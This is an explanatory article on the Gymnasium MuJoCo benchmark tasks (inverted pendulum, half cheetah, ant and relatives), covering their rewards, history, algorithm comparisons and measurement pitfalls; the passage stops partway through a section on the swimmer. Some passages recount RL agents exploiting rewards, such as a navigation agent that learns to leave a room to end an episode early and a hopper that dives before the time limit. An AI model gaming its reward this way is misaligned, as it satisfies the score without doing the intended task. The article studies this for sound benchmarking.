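# What the inverted pendulum, half cheetah and ant tasks can and cannot show about reinforcement learning algorithms

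## What the tasks are and how an algorithm is scored on them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The inverted pendulum, the half cheetah and the ant are three simulated tasks that researchers have used for about a decade to compare reinforcement learning algorithms. In the pendulum task, a cart has to keep a pole upright. In the other two, a jointed body has to run forward as fast as it can. All three run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. Researchers usually get them from Gymnasium, a free software library that the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains as the successor to OpenAI Gym.

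Papers that propose a new algorithm commonly report its scores on such tasks beside those of older algorithms, and readers tend to take a higher score as a sign of a better algorithm. The strength of that inference depends first on how the score is calculated.

### The learning loop

Every task runs as the same loop. The simulator has a *state*, which for a running body is the position and velocity of each of its parts. The agent receives an *observation*, a list of numbers describing all or most of that state. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an *action*, which in these tasks is a list of forces or torques. The simulator applies the action, advances by a fraction of a second, and returns a new observation and a number, the *reward*. From time to time, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *Gymnasium*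 (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the library, which runs this loop with two commands: "reset", which puts the body in a starting position, and "step", which executes one action.

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from a starting position to a fall or a time limit. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode, and it is the score that papers report. Most algorithms train on a slightly different quantity, in which later rewards count for less. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. Rewards more than a few hundred steps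 ahead therefore have little effect on training, while the reported return counts every step of an episode equally. For steady running the two measures mostly agree, since a gait that is fast now will still be fast ten seconds later.

How an episode ends affects what an algorithm learns. Towers and colleagues call an ending *termination* if it depends on the state, such as a fallen pole, and *truncation* if it comes only from a time limit. Many algorithms estimate the *value* of a state, meaning the discounted reward still to come. After a termination no more reward can come, so the value is zero. After a truncation the body could have kept going, so the algorithm should use its own estimate of the final state's value in place of the rewards it didn't get to collect. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car. If the finish line terminates the episode, the car can cross it out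 of control without losing any reward. If the finish line truncates the episode, the algorithm has a reason to make the car drive as though the race continued, which is slower at the end but safer.

A *run* is one complete training of an algorithm from scratch. Each run uses random values for the initial weights of the network, the starting positions of the body and the variation in the actions that the policy tries. The *random seed* is the number that determines these values. Two runs with the same code and settings but different seeds produce different policies, and sometimes very different returns.

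### The three tasks

The current Gymnasium versions of the three tasks carry the suffix v5. With the default settings, an episode of each task lasts at most 1,000 steps.

| Task | Observations | Actions | Reward per step | What ends an episode early | Reward threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 1 force, from −3 to 3 | 1 while the pole is within 0.2 radians of upright | The pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians | 950 |
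| Half cheetah | 17 | 6 torques, each from −1 to 1 | Forward speed − 0.1 × the sum of the squared actions | Nothing | 4,800 |
| Ant | 105 | 8 torques, each from −1 to 1 | 1 + forward speed − 0.5 × the sum of the squared actions − 0.0005 × the sum of the squared contact forces | The torso's height leaves the range 0.2 to 1.0 | 6,000 |

The pendulum is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to it. The Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* page specifies four observations (the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each) and one action, which pushes the cart left or right. The 0.2 radian limit on the pole's angle is about 11 degrees. Each episode begins with the pole almost upright and almost still, because the starting positions and velocities are random and no larger than 0.01. The policy therefore only has to correct small deviations before they grow, and never has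 to swing the pole up from below.

The half cheetah is a flat figure with one back leg and one front leg that moves in a vertical plane. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, it has nine body parts and eight joints. The torso and head form a rigid piece, and the six torques act on the thighs, shins and feet. Eight of the observations are heights and angles, and nine are velocities. By default the policy does not receive the distance covered so far, so the gait cannot depend on the body's position along the track. Since no action can exceed 1 in size, the penalty for effort is at most 0.6 per step, the same as the reward for 0.6 metres per second of speed. Falling does not end the episode, so a half cheetah that lands on its back still earns the usual reward for any forward movement.

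The ant moves in three dimensions. It has a torso and four legs, each with a motor at the hip and another at the ankle. It is 75 cm tall and weighs 911 grams, according to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page. Of its 105 observations, 27 are positions and velocities, and 78 are contact forces, six for each of 13 body parts. The reward has four terms. The first is a *survival bonus* of 1 for each step in which the torso stays within the allowed range of heights. The second rewards forward speed, as in the half cheetah task. The third is a penalty for effort, which is much larger than the half cheetah's because eight motors at full torque would subtract 4 per step. The fourth is a much smaller penalty for contact forces. The task's code clips each force to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, so this penalty stays below 0.04 per step.

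Readers need a task's version number as well as its name to identify it. By convention, Gymnasium raises that number whenever a change alters the task's behaviour, according to Towers and colleagues. The ant's observation had 111 numbers in version 3. Version 4 dropped the contact forces from the default observation, which left 27 numbers, and version 5 restored most of the forces. EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a task in parallel, still offers the 111-number format under the old name, according to its *Mujoco (gym)* documentation. Some revisions also corrected faults in the rewards. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview recommends version 5, with versions 2 to 4 kept available so that researchers can reproduce older results. It also warns that the simulator's exact behaviour shifts slightly between MuJoCo releases. Returns of 5,000 on the ant in a 2018 paper and a 2026 paper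 may therefore come from tasks with different observations and slightly different rewards.

### From rewards to a return

Suppose a half cheetah averages 5 metres per second over an episode and its penalty averages 0.3 per step, which corresponds to all six motors working at about 70% of full torque. The average reward per step is then 5 − 0.3 = 4.7, and 1,000 steps give a return of 4,700. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the episode covers 50 seconds of simulated time and the body travels 250 metres.

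Other gaits also score 4,700, such as running at 4.8 metres per second with a penalty of 0.1, or at 5.3 metres per second with every motor at its limit. The return combines speed and economy of effort with fixed weights. It does not measure whether the gait looks natural or whether the body would recover from a push.

The pendulum's reward is 1 per step, so its return is the number of steps the pole stays up, and it cannot exceed 1,000. Two algorithms whose pendulums never fall both score exactly 1,000, even if one would do much better on a harder task. The half cheetah's return has no such ceiling. A faster gait raises it as long as the reward for the extra speed exceeds the penalty for the extra effort. An ant that stood still for a full episode with its motors off would collect about 1,000 from the survival bonus, and any return above that has to come from running.

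The Farama Foundation's *Register and Make* page defines the *reward threshold* in the table as the return at which an agent counts as having learnt the task. The running body in the example falls just short of the half cheetah's threshold of 4,800. With the same penalty, it would need to average 5.1 metres per second to reach it. For the ant, a return of 6,000 means that forward speed minus penalties averages about 5 per step, on top of the bonus. These thresholds are conventions written into the library and don't mark any change in the physics. They roughly indicate whether a reported return is low or high, and a paper can still rank two algorithms when both are far above the threshold or both far below it.

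### Five algorithms

Comparisons on these tasks involve dozens of algorithms, but five appear often. These five differ most in what they do with past experience, which is the record of observations, actions and rewards from earlier steps.

**TRPO** (trust region policy optimization) collects a batch of experience with the current policy and uses it to improve that policy, while limiting how much each update can change the probabilities of its actions. It then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

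*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed **PPO**, or proximal policy optimization, as a simpler successor to TRPO. PPO replaces TRPO's explicit limit with a training objective that gives no further credit for making a good action more likely, or a bad one less likely, once its probability has changed by about 20%. This allows several passes over each fresh batch with ordinary gradient methods. Like TRPO, PPO then discards the batch.

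*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced **DDPG**, or deep deterministic policy gradient, which stores its past experience and samples from it at random throughout training. One network learns to estimate the future reward of an action in a given state. A second network, the policy, shifts its output towards the actions for which the first network's estimates are highest (*Reward Machines*, 2020).

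**SAC** (soft actor-critic; Haarnoja and colleagues, 2018) also reuses stored experience and learns to estimate future reward, but it adds a bonus for keeping its choice of actions varied. It generally performs better and more consistently than DDPG, and later papers often use it as the baseline to outperform.

**TD-MPC2**, a more recent algorithm, learns a model of how the task responds to actions. At each step, it uses this model to try out many short sequences of actions, then takes the first action of the best sequence. It can learn from relatively few simulated steps, but each step requires much more computing.

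An algorithm that reuses experience tends to need fewer steps to reach a given return, which researchers call *sample efficiency*. TRPO and PPO need more steps but less computation per step, so when simulation is fast, their training can take less real time, or *wall-clock time*.

### How a comparison runs

The usual protocol has changed little. Researchers choose a handful of tasks and train each algorithm on each task for about a million steps, repeating the training with a few random seeds. They then plot the mean return against the number of steps and declare the algorithm with the highest curve the winner. On the half cheetah, a million steps is 1,000 full episodes, or just under 14 hours of simulated running.

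The paper that introduced PPO is an influential example of the protocol, since PPO has become one of the most popular algorithms that learn only from fresh experience (*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2024). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first compared several versions of their method on seven Gym tasks, including the inverted pendulum and the half cheetah but not the ant. They said they chose tasks that require little computation. They trained every version for one million steps with three seeds per task and scored each run by its mean return over the last 100 episodes. Because returns differ in scale between tasks, they shifted and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. They then averaged each version's scores over its 21 runs.

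The version with the 20% limit scored highest, at 0.82. Limits of 10% and 30% scored 0.76 and 0.70, and the best version that used a penalty instead of a clipped objective scored 0.74. A version with no restraint on its updates averaged −0.39. Its average was negative only because of half cheetah, one of the seven tasks, where it ended far below the random policy.

After choosing the 20% limit, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO's learning curves with those of TRPO and four other methods, again over one million steps. They concluded that PPO did better on almost all of the tasks.

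Several choices in this procedure affect the result. The normalised score depends on the other algorithms in the table, so a reader cannot tell from 0.82 how fast the half cheetah ran, and adding a much stronger algorithm would lower every other score. The last 100 episodes are part of training, when the policy is still changing and its actions still include random variation. On the half cheetah, where no episode ends early, they make up the last tenth of the run. Other researchers pause training at intervals and run separate test episodes without the random variation, which usually gives higher returns. The horizontal axis shows simulated steps, so the curves compare sample efficiency. Plotting them against hours of computing could rank the algorithms differently.

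The winner can also depend on whether the measure rewards fast learning or final performance. In the same paper, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari video games, rather than on simulated bodies. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when the measure was mean reward over all of training, which favours fast learners. ACER won 28 and PPO 19 when the same runs were judged by the last 100 episodes. A claim that one algorithm "outperforms" another is therefore incomplete without the measure and the length of training.

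### The score of a policy and the score of an algorithm

A return is a score for a single policy. An algorithm produces a different policy in each run, so its score has to summarise what it tends to produce. Scoring an algorithm therefore requires different evidence from scoring a policy.

Scoring a policy requires only stopping training, running the policy for many episodes from random starting positions, and averaging the returns. In *Expert*, Andreas Kallinteris published a recording of such runs for an inverted pendulum policy that SAC had trained for a million steps. It holds 100 episodes and 100,000 steps, so every episode must have run to the limit of 1,000 steps, and the policy never let the pole fall. His *Expert* recording for the ant, also made with a SAC policy, holds 2,026 episodes and 2,000,000 steps. The average episode therefore lasted 987 steps, so a small share ended early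 even with a fine-tuned policy.

Neither recording is evidence of how often SAC succeeds. Measuring that would require training many policies with different seeds and counting both successes and failures. The number of training steps also matters. Kallinteris recorded two half cheetah policies trained with the same implementation of TQC, an algorithm related to SAC. Kallinteris describes the *Medium* policy, trained for 6 million steps, as running fast, and the *Expert* policy, trained for 25 million, as running very fast. Both results show what TQC can do on this task, but a table with one number per algorithm would have to omit one of them. Training for the usual million steps would have ended long before either result was reached.

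Scores for a policy and scores for an algorithm are easy to confuse because papers report both in the same unit. A video of a running ant, or the best return from five runs, describes one policy. To describe the algorithm, a paper can report the mean over all five runs, but that mean applies only to that version of the task, that number of training steps and those hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the researcher chose before training).

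## How these tasks became the standard test

Laboratories can compare algorithms this way only if they run the same tasks, and before about 2016 they mostly did not. The inverted pendulum task is almost half a century older than the library that made it easy to download. The half cheetah and the ant each first appeared in a paper on a narrower question than which algorithm is best.

### Pole balancing

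Control engineers study the upright pole because it is one of the simplest systems that falls over without constant correction. For a weight on a light rod of length l with a fixed base, the angular acceleration is (g/l) sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its acceleration therefore increases as it tilts further, and with a rod one metre long, a small tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every third of a second. An engineer who knows the equations can work out a rule that moves the cart under the falling pole. For small tilts, a weighted sum of the four state variables is enough.

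Researchers in machine learning made the task harder by withholding the equations of motion from the learning program. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) describes reinforcement learning as optimal control when the dynamics are unknown, and remarks that the two research communities have remained almost entirely separate. Engineers used the cart and pole to test methods of designing a controller, while learning researchers used it to test whether a program could find one by itself.

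In *BOXES: An Experiment in Adaptive Control* (1968), Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers described a program that learned to balance a pole on a cart. The program divided the possible states of the cart and pole into a grid of boxes. For each box, it recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it chose the push with the better record. Michie and Chambers wanted to show that a program could master a control problem by splitting it into many small, nearly independent decisions, with no teacher and no model of the physics. A University of New South Wales page, *BOXES*, calls the algorithm one of the first examples of reinforcement learning.

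Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used the same task in an argument about neural networks. Their learner received a signal only when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart reached the end of its track, so it had to work out which of a long series of pushes had caused the failure. The learner consisted of two simulated neurons. One chose the pushes, and the other, the *critic*, learned to predict failure and turned each change in its prediction into an immediate signal of whether things were getting better or worse. They argued that a single unit inside a larger network faces a learning problem at least as difficult as this one, so balancing the pole with two units made larger networks of such units more plausible.

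DDPG and SAC still use critics, which are networks that estimate future reward. Much of the task is also the same. In the 1983 version, the pole counted as fallen at 12 degrees, and in Gymnasium the limit is about 11. The main change is that a policy now chooses how hard to push, whereas the earlier learners could only push left or right with a fixed force.

Jervis and Fallside (1992) tried the 1983 method on a real pendulum and reported, in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, that it improved with practice. They believed this was the first time a reinforcement learning controller had learned on a real pendulum in real time. By 2005 the task was familiar enough for Brownlee to call it a "pseudo-standard benchmark" in *The Pole Balancing Problem*. But researchers wrote their own simulations, with their own limits and failure rules, so the details of the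 task varied.

### The running bodies

The half cheetah comes from Paweł Wawrzyński's *A Cat-Like Robot Real-Time Learning to Run* (2009). Wawrzyński worked on actor-critic algorithms, in which one component chooses actions and another evaluates them, as in the 1983 pole experiment. These algorithms originally used each piece of experience once and then discarded it, which made them too slow for a real machine. He asked whether storing and reusing experience would make them fast enough, and used the half cheetah as a demanding example. His algorithm found a running policy after about four hours of the simulated robot's time. DDPG and SAC later reused experience in much the same way, so the half cheetah came from a study of a technique that now does well on it.

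The one-legged hopper, a close relative of the half cheetah in the Gym set, came from research on controllers that plan using known equations of motion rather than learn by trial and error. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trace it to a 2011 paper by Tom Erez, Yuval Tassa and Emanuel Todorov, the earliest mention they know of. The controller in that paper repeatedly planned a short way ahead. Such planners can go wrong when a foot hits the ground, because the forces change abruptly, so Erez and colleagues computed an ideal hopping cycle in advance and used it to judge where each short plan ended. They then tested whether the hopper could recover from shoves while the planning ran live on a laptop, and it did.

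The ant appeared in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) by John Schulman, Philipp Moritz and colleagues. Their question was statistical. To improve a policy, an algorithm needs to know whether an action did better or worse than usual, a quantity called its *advantage*. Adding up all the rewards that followed gives a very noisy answer, because those rewards also depend on hundreds of later actions. Relying on a learned estimate of the value V of each state is less noisy, but wrong wherever the estimate is wrong. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues combined the two:

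advantage = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t and γ is the discount factor. Each δ measures how much better one step turned out than the value estimate predicted, essentially the signal the 1983 critic produced. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula relies on the value estimate after a single step, and at 1 it counts all later rewards in full. The experiments used a cart and pole, a four-legged body with eight motors and a two-legged body. Values of λ somewhat below 1 worked best. The four-legged body was included to show that the method could handle running in three dimensions.

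None of these authors needed anyone else to use their simulated body. Voelcker and colleagues distinguish an engineer, who runs a simulator to obtain a particular controller, from a researcher, who runs a benchmark to judge a method of obtaining controllers and need not care about the controller itself. Erez and colleagues cared whether the hopper stayed up. A researcher who reports a half cheetah score today usually has no use for the controller and is interested in the score only as a sign of how the algorithm would do on other tasks.

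### From separate experiments to shared suites

Researchers had a common simulator before they had common tasks. Todorov, Erez and Tassa, who also wrote the hopper paper, presented MuJoCo in 2012 as a physics engine for controllers that plan with a model. Such planners try out huge numbers of possible movements, so speed was a main aim. On a 12-core computer, MuJoCo could evaluate the motion of a three-dimensional humanoid about 400,000 times per second. Learning by trial and error also needs huge numbers of simulated steps, and reinforcement learning researchers soon adopted the engine. The paper that introduced TRPO used it for a swimmer, a hopper and a two-legged walker. The paper that introduced DDPG used it for more than 20 tasks, including a cheetah modelled closely on Wawrzyński's. The groups did not yet use the same bodies, rewards or episode lengths.

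In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), Yan Duan, Xi Chen and colleagues argued that progress on continuous control, where actions are forces rather than button presses, was hard to measure without a shared set of tasks. Researchers who worked on video games already had one in the Atari games. Duan and colleagues released 31 tasks, ranging from balancing a pole to sending an ant through a maze, in a software package called rllab. They included their own implementations of algorithms such as TRPO and DDPG. All the algorithms did poorly on the hardest group of tasks, in which a body had to navigate as well as move.

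OpenAI released Gym in the same year and included several of the rllab tasks. Schulman co-wrote the ant paper, the rllab comparison and the Gym paper, which helps to explain why the same bodies moved so quickly from one to the next. Gym kept the pole and the running bodies but left out the navigation tasks. A task that every algorithm fails can't be used to rank them, while scores on the running tasks varied widely. Gym also gave every task the same simple interface, so a researcher could switch from the half cheetah to the ant by changing one name in the code. Greg Brockman, Vicki Cheung and colleagues wrote in *OpenAI Gym* (2016) that they meant its public scoreboards to encourage people to share code and ideas, not to create a competition.

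*DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), by Tassa, Yotam Doron and colleagues, described Gym's tasks as the de facto benchmark for continuous control. It introduced a suite with similar bodies but more uniform rules. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and each episode lasts 1,000 steps, so every task has a maximum return of 1,000 and averages across tasks are easier to interpret. The suite's cheetah receives a reward proportional to its speed up to 10 metres per second, after which the reward stays constant. Tasks with the same name in the two suites can also differ in other ways. According to Voelcker and colleagues, the DeepMind suite's hopper has one more body part and one more motor than Gym's, and an episode continues after it falls.

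### Why researchers adopted them

The tasks were cheap and fast to run. A simulated ant does not break, wear out or need someone to stand it up after a fall. MuJoCo needed a paid licence until Google DeepMind bought it in 2021 and then released the code, but a licence cost far less than a robot. An ordinary processor can simulate in minutes a million half cheetah steps, equivalent to almost 14 hours of running. This speed mattered when a comparison involved several algorithms, tasks and seeds.

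That advantage has shrunk as algorithms have grown. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) timed a million steps of half cheetah training on the same hardware. MR.Q, which does not plan ahead, took 10 hours, TD-MPC2 took 45, and their own method, MRS.Q, took 53. At 53 hours, the simulated body runs at about a quarter of real speed, because nearly all the time goes into learning and planning.

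The tasks also attracted researchers because Gym supplied a fixed reward for each one. Anyone who trains a new robot has to decide what to reward, and a poor choice can ruin the result. With the reward already set, researchers could not choose a bad one or adjust it to favour their own method.

Once enough papers had used the tasks, researchers had a reason to keep using them, since they could compare a new algorithm with published scores instead of running its rivals themselves. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, compared their algorithm, DR.Q, with 14 others on the Gym tasks and took most of the rival scores from earlier papers. This saves months of computing, but it assumes that an algorithm would score about the same if it were run again. For TD-MPC2 on the half cheetah, Lyu and colleagues copied a mean return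 of 15,078. Chang and colleagues ran the code again on the same version of the task for the same million steps and got 11,188, with a wide 95% interval from 6,871 to 15,475.

These reasons all concern convenience, and none shows that the half cheetah or the ant resembles the problems researchers ultimately want to solve. Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers across the field choose benchmarks on intuitive grounds, such as an interest in "legged robots", and seldom justify the choice. The popularity of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that they are good tests, and mainly shows that they were available, affordable and already in use.

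### How far scores have risen

The half cheetah gives the clearest record of progress because its return has no fixed maximum. The 2018 figures in the table below are for TD3, an improved form of DDPG that Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger introduced that year. TD7 is TD3's 2023 successor.

| Algorithm | Half cheetah return | Who reported it | Task and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (2015) | about 1,900 | Duan and colleagues, 2016 | rllab version, 500-step episodes, averaged over all of training |
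| DDPG (2015) | about 2,100 | Duan and colleagues, 2016 | The same |
| TD3 (2018) | about 9,600 | Fujimoto and colleagues, 2018 | Gym version 1, best average within 1 million steps |
| PPO (2017) | 1,744 | Lyu and colleagues, 2026 | Version 4, after 1 million steps |
| TD3 (2018) | 10,574 | Lyu and colleagues, 2026 | The same |
| TD7 (2023) | 17,433 | Lyu and colleagues, 2026 | The same |
| DR.Q (2026) | 14,775 | Lyu and colleagues, 2026 | The same |

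The rise from about 2,000 in 2016 to 9,600 in 2018 overstates the progress. Episodes in rllab were half as long, so the same running speed earned about half the return. Duan and colleagues also averaged over all of training, including the early period when the body could barely move, while Fujimoto and colleagues reported the best point on the average curve. But the rllab runs lasted far more than a million steps, which favoured the older algorithms.

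The last four rows can be compared more fairly because they share a task version and a training length. TD3 scored six times as much as PPO, partly because a million steps is a short run for PPO. TD7 scored about 65% more than TD3, and its policy averaged at least 17.4 metres per second, or more than 60 kilometres per hour. DR.Q, three years newer than TD7, scored lower on the half cheetah but about 50% higher on the humanoid, the largest body in the Gym set. Lyu and colleagues were aiming for one set of hyperparameters that works across many suites, rather than a record on the half cheetah.

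Scores on the ant have risen in a similar way. In the same comparison, PPO reached 1,584, TD3 reached 3,942 and DR.Q reached about 8,100. On the humanoid, which has 17 motors, scores rose from 477 with PPO to 5,165 with TD3 and 11,239 with DR.Q.

Pole balancing leaves almost no room for improvement. The inverted pendulum is not among the five Gym tasks that Lyu and colleagues describe as the most commonly adopted, but they did include the DeepMind Control Suite's version of pole balancing, where the maximum score is 1,000. All nine algorithms with a reported score got between 996 and 999, and these differences are too small to show which algorithm is better.

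The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, wrote in its announcement of version 5 that algorithms such as TD3 and SAC can solve "even the most complex of the MuJoCo problems", and that the field needs more complex robotic tasks. The claim that these problems can be solved is fair if solving a task means learning to do what its name suggests, such as running without falling. But scores have kept rising since TD3, and DR.Q more than doubled its return on both the ant and the humanoid. TD3's 3,942 on the ant is also well short of 6,000, Gymnasium's current threshold for counting that task as learnt. The running tasks can still separate algorithms by speed of learning and by final return, but they have lost most of their value as a test of whether an algorithm can learn to control a jointed body at all.

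The Farama Foundation also concedes that the robot models date from around 2012 and are unrealistic. Version 5 therefore lets users load models of real machines into the old tasks. In the announcement's example, the Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, replaces the ant once the user changes the allowed range of heights and the penalty for effort.

Researchers have so far kept the old tasks and added harder ones. Lyu and colleagues tested DR.Q on 73 tasks, five from Gym and the rest from the DeepMind Control Suite and HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated model of a commercial humanoid robot. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WarpSAC*, used 67 tasks from eight families, including Gym, and also ran a trained policy on a real humanoid. They class the Gym tasks as a setting where data are scarce, in contrast to newer simulators that run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor.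 Researchers once chose the Gym tasks partly because they ran quickly, but they are now slow by comparison.

Chang and colleagues tested MRS.Q on more than 50 tasks and summarised the results in four averages, one for Gym, one for the DeepMind Control Suite and two for HumanoidBench. The half cheetah and the ant each make up a fifth of the Gym average. For each Gym task, they subtracted a random policy's return from both the algorithm's return and TD3's, then divided the first result by the second, so they still measure new algorithms against one from 2018.

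## What the rewards, rules and code of the tasks actually test

The returns of the five main Gym tasks measure different things, although averaging them treats them as the same kind of quantity. The half cheetah can earn a positive return only by moving, while a humanoid can collect thousands of points without taking a step. Anyone can work this out from the documentation and some arithmetic, without training a policy.

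### The survival bonus

The humanoid is a person-like body with 17 motors. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page gives its reward per step as

5 + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × the sum of the squared actions − a penalty for contact forces

The 5 is the survival bonus, which the humanoid receives at each step while its torso height stays between 1.0 and 2.0. No action can exceed 0.4 in size, so the penalty for effort is at most about 0.27 per step. A humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 steps therefore scores close to 5,000. Each step lasts 0.015 seconds, so a metre of forward progress earns 1.25/0.015, or about 83 points, the same as standing still for a quarter of a second.

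Researchers often measure sample efficiency by counting the episodes an algorithm needs to reach a fixed return. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports that one group had set the humanoid's threshold at 2,500 and another at 5,280. A humanoid can reach 2,500 by standing for 500 steps, or 7.5 seconds. To reach 5,280, it has to stay up for the whole 15-second episode and move forward about 3.4 metres. The paper concludes that neither threshold is meaningful for locomotion and uses 6,000 instead, which requires an average speed of at least 0.8 metres per second.

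TD3's mean return of 5,165 on the humanoid is close to the score for standing still. A humanoid that ran as fast as DR.Q's, which earned about 11.2 points per step, and fell after 460 steps would get about the same return. The mean return alone is therefore not enough to distinguish these two policies.

An ant collects 1,000 points by standing still, which matters little once it runs well but matters a lot when returns are low. Mania and colleagues read ant returns after 10 million steps off the graphs in the paper that introduced SAC, and got about 200 for DDPG and about 0 for TRPO. Both are lower than the return of an ant with its motors switched off.

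*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports distances as well as returns, which few papers do. A language model wrote parts of each controller as short programs, and random search then fitted the numerical weights. The controller for the walker, a flat two-legged body that receives a bonus of 1 per step, had a return of 1,389 but moved only 3.12 metres in 1,000 steps. About 1,000 of that return came from the bonus and 390 from walking. The humanoid had a return of 473 and ended 0.44 metres behind its starting point. The half cheetah, which receives no bonus, had a return of 3,959 and covered 213 metres. The walker's return was about a third of the half cheetah's even though it had barely learnt to walk, so comparing returns alone could mislead a reader about how much each had learnt.

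### Ending an episode on a fall

Early termination ends an episode when the body falls, so a fallen humanoid loses the bonus for every remaining step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 5 per step that continues indefinitely adds up to 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, and a fall reduces this to zero. Moving one metre per second faster for a single step adds only 1.25. Early in training, an algorithm therefore gains far more from keeping the body upright than from moving it. Early termination also saves simulation time, because the algorithm doesn't collect hundreds of steps of a body lying on the floor.

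This guidance only works if a typical step earns a positive reward. If most steps earn a negative one, an agent can do better by ending the episode early. In a blog post, Irpan (2018) repeated a colleague's story of an agent that was being trained to navigate a room. Most of its rewards were negative and leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, so it learned to leave. The ant starts training in a similar position. If its eight torques are uniformly random, the penalty for effort averages 1.33 per step, which is more than the bonus of 1. Until an algorithm learns to use smaller torques, the ant loses more reward by staying up than by falling.

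The bonus can also hinder learning. Mania and colleagues found that it led their random search method to policies that stood still for 1,000 steps, because almost any attempt to walk began with a fall. They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation. They suspected that the designers had added it for algorithms that vary their actions at random, which keeps the body moving anyway. If so, the reward suits some kinds of algorithm better than others, which may account for part of a difference in their returns.

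The rules for ending an episode are also only a rough test for a fall. The Farama Foundation defines a healthy ant by the height of its torso, regardless of which way up it is, so an ant on its back keeps earning the bonus for staying healthy if its torso is high enough.

### Mistaking a time limit for a fall

Most episodes of a good policy end at the time limit, when the body could have kept going. The original Gym tasks reported this ending to the algorithm in the same way as a fall. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed that this had led common implementations to treat reaching the time limit as if the body had fallen.

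A pole that never falls shows the size of the error. It earns 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. After each step, an algorithm such as DDPG moves its estimate V of the state's value towards a target:

- reward, if the episode has terminated
- reward + 0.99 × V(next state), otherwise

In the middle of an episode, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the code treats the time limit as a termination, the target on the last step is 1. The pole is upright in both cases and the observation does not include the time, so the network receives contradictory targets for the same input. The error also spreads to earlier steps. With 100 steps left, the discounted rewards before the limit add up to 63, and with 10 steps left they add up to 9.6. The average of this sum over all steps is about 90 in a 1,000-step episode and about 69 in a 300-step episode,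 instead of 100.

Pardo and colleagues observed this in PPO on the inverted pendulum. The standard version slowly learned a single average value for the whole episode. When they added the remaining time to the observation, PPO quickly learned how the value declines towards the end. This addition improved performance on several of the 19 Gym tasks they tested. On the walker and the humanoid, standard PPO often kept pace at first and then levelled off. They attributed this to the bodies falling less often as the policies improved, so that more episodes reached the time limit and caused more contradictions. The half cheetah task never terminates early, so every episode ends at the time limit from the start of training.

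The right correction depends on what the policy is for. If only the first 1,000 steps matter, the policy should receive the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopper this way with a limit of 300 steps, and it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. If the body should keep going indefinitely, the algorithm should use its value estimate for the last state, as in the second line above. A hopper trained with this correction in 200-step episodes went on to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

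Benchmark scores do not distinguish these aims. The reported return counts only the first 1,000 steps, so a hopper that dives at the end can outscore one that would have kept hopping. And if only one of two algorithms has the time-limit error in its code, comparing their scores partly measures the effect of that error.

### The discount factor and the swimmer

Algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards, but papers report the undiscounted return, and handling time limits correctly does not remove this difference. The difference is harmless for steady running, but not if a body can gain speed now by giving up speed later.

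The swimmer is three rods joined end to end in a fluid, with two motors that bend the joints. It cannot fall and gets no survival bonus. For years, papers reported that reinforcement learning algorithms barely reached a return of 100 on it, while methods that search directly for policies with a high total return passed 300. Many authors took this as evidence for direct search. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues, 2022) examined how the policies moved. The high-scoring ones moved like a snake, while the low-scoring ones threw the tail forward for a burst of speed and then stayed stuck in a bent shape.

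As a simplified example of why an algorithm would choose the second behaviour, suppose the throw earns 1 per step for 60 steps and nothing afterwards, while the snake-like motion earns 0.35 on every step.

| Discount factor | Throwing the tail | Snake-like motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 45 | 35 |
| 0.9999 | 60 | 333 |
| 1 (the reported return) | 60 | 350 |

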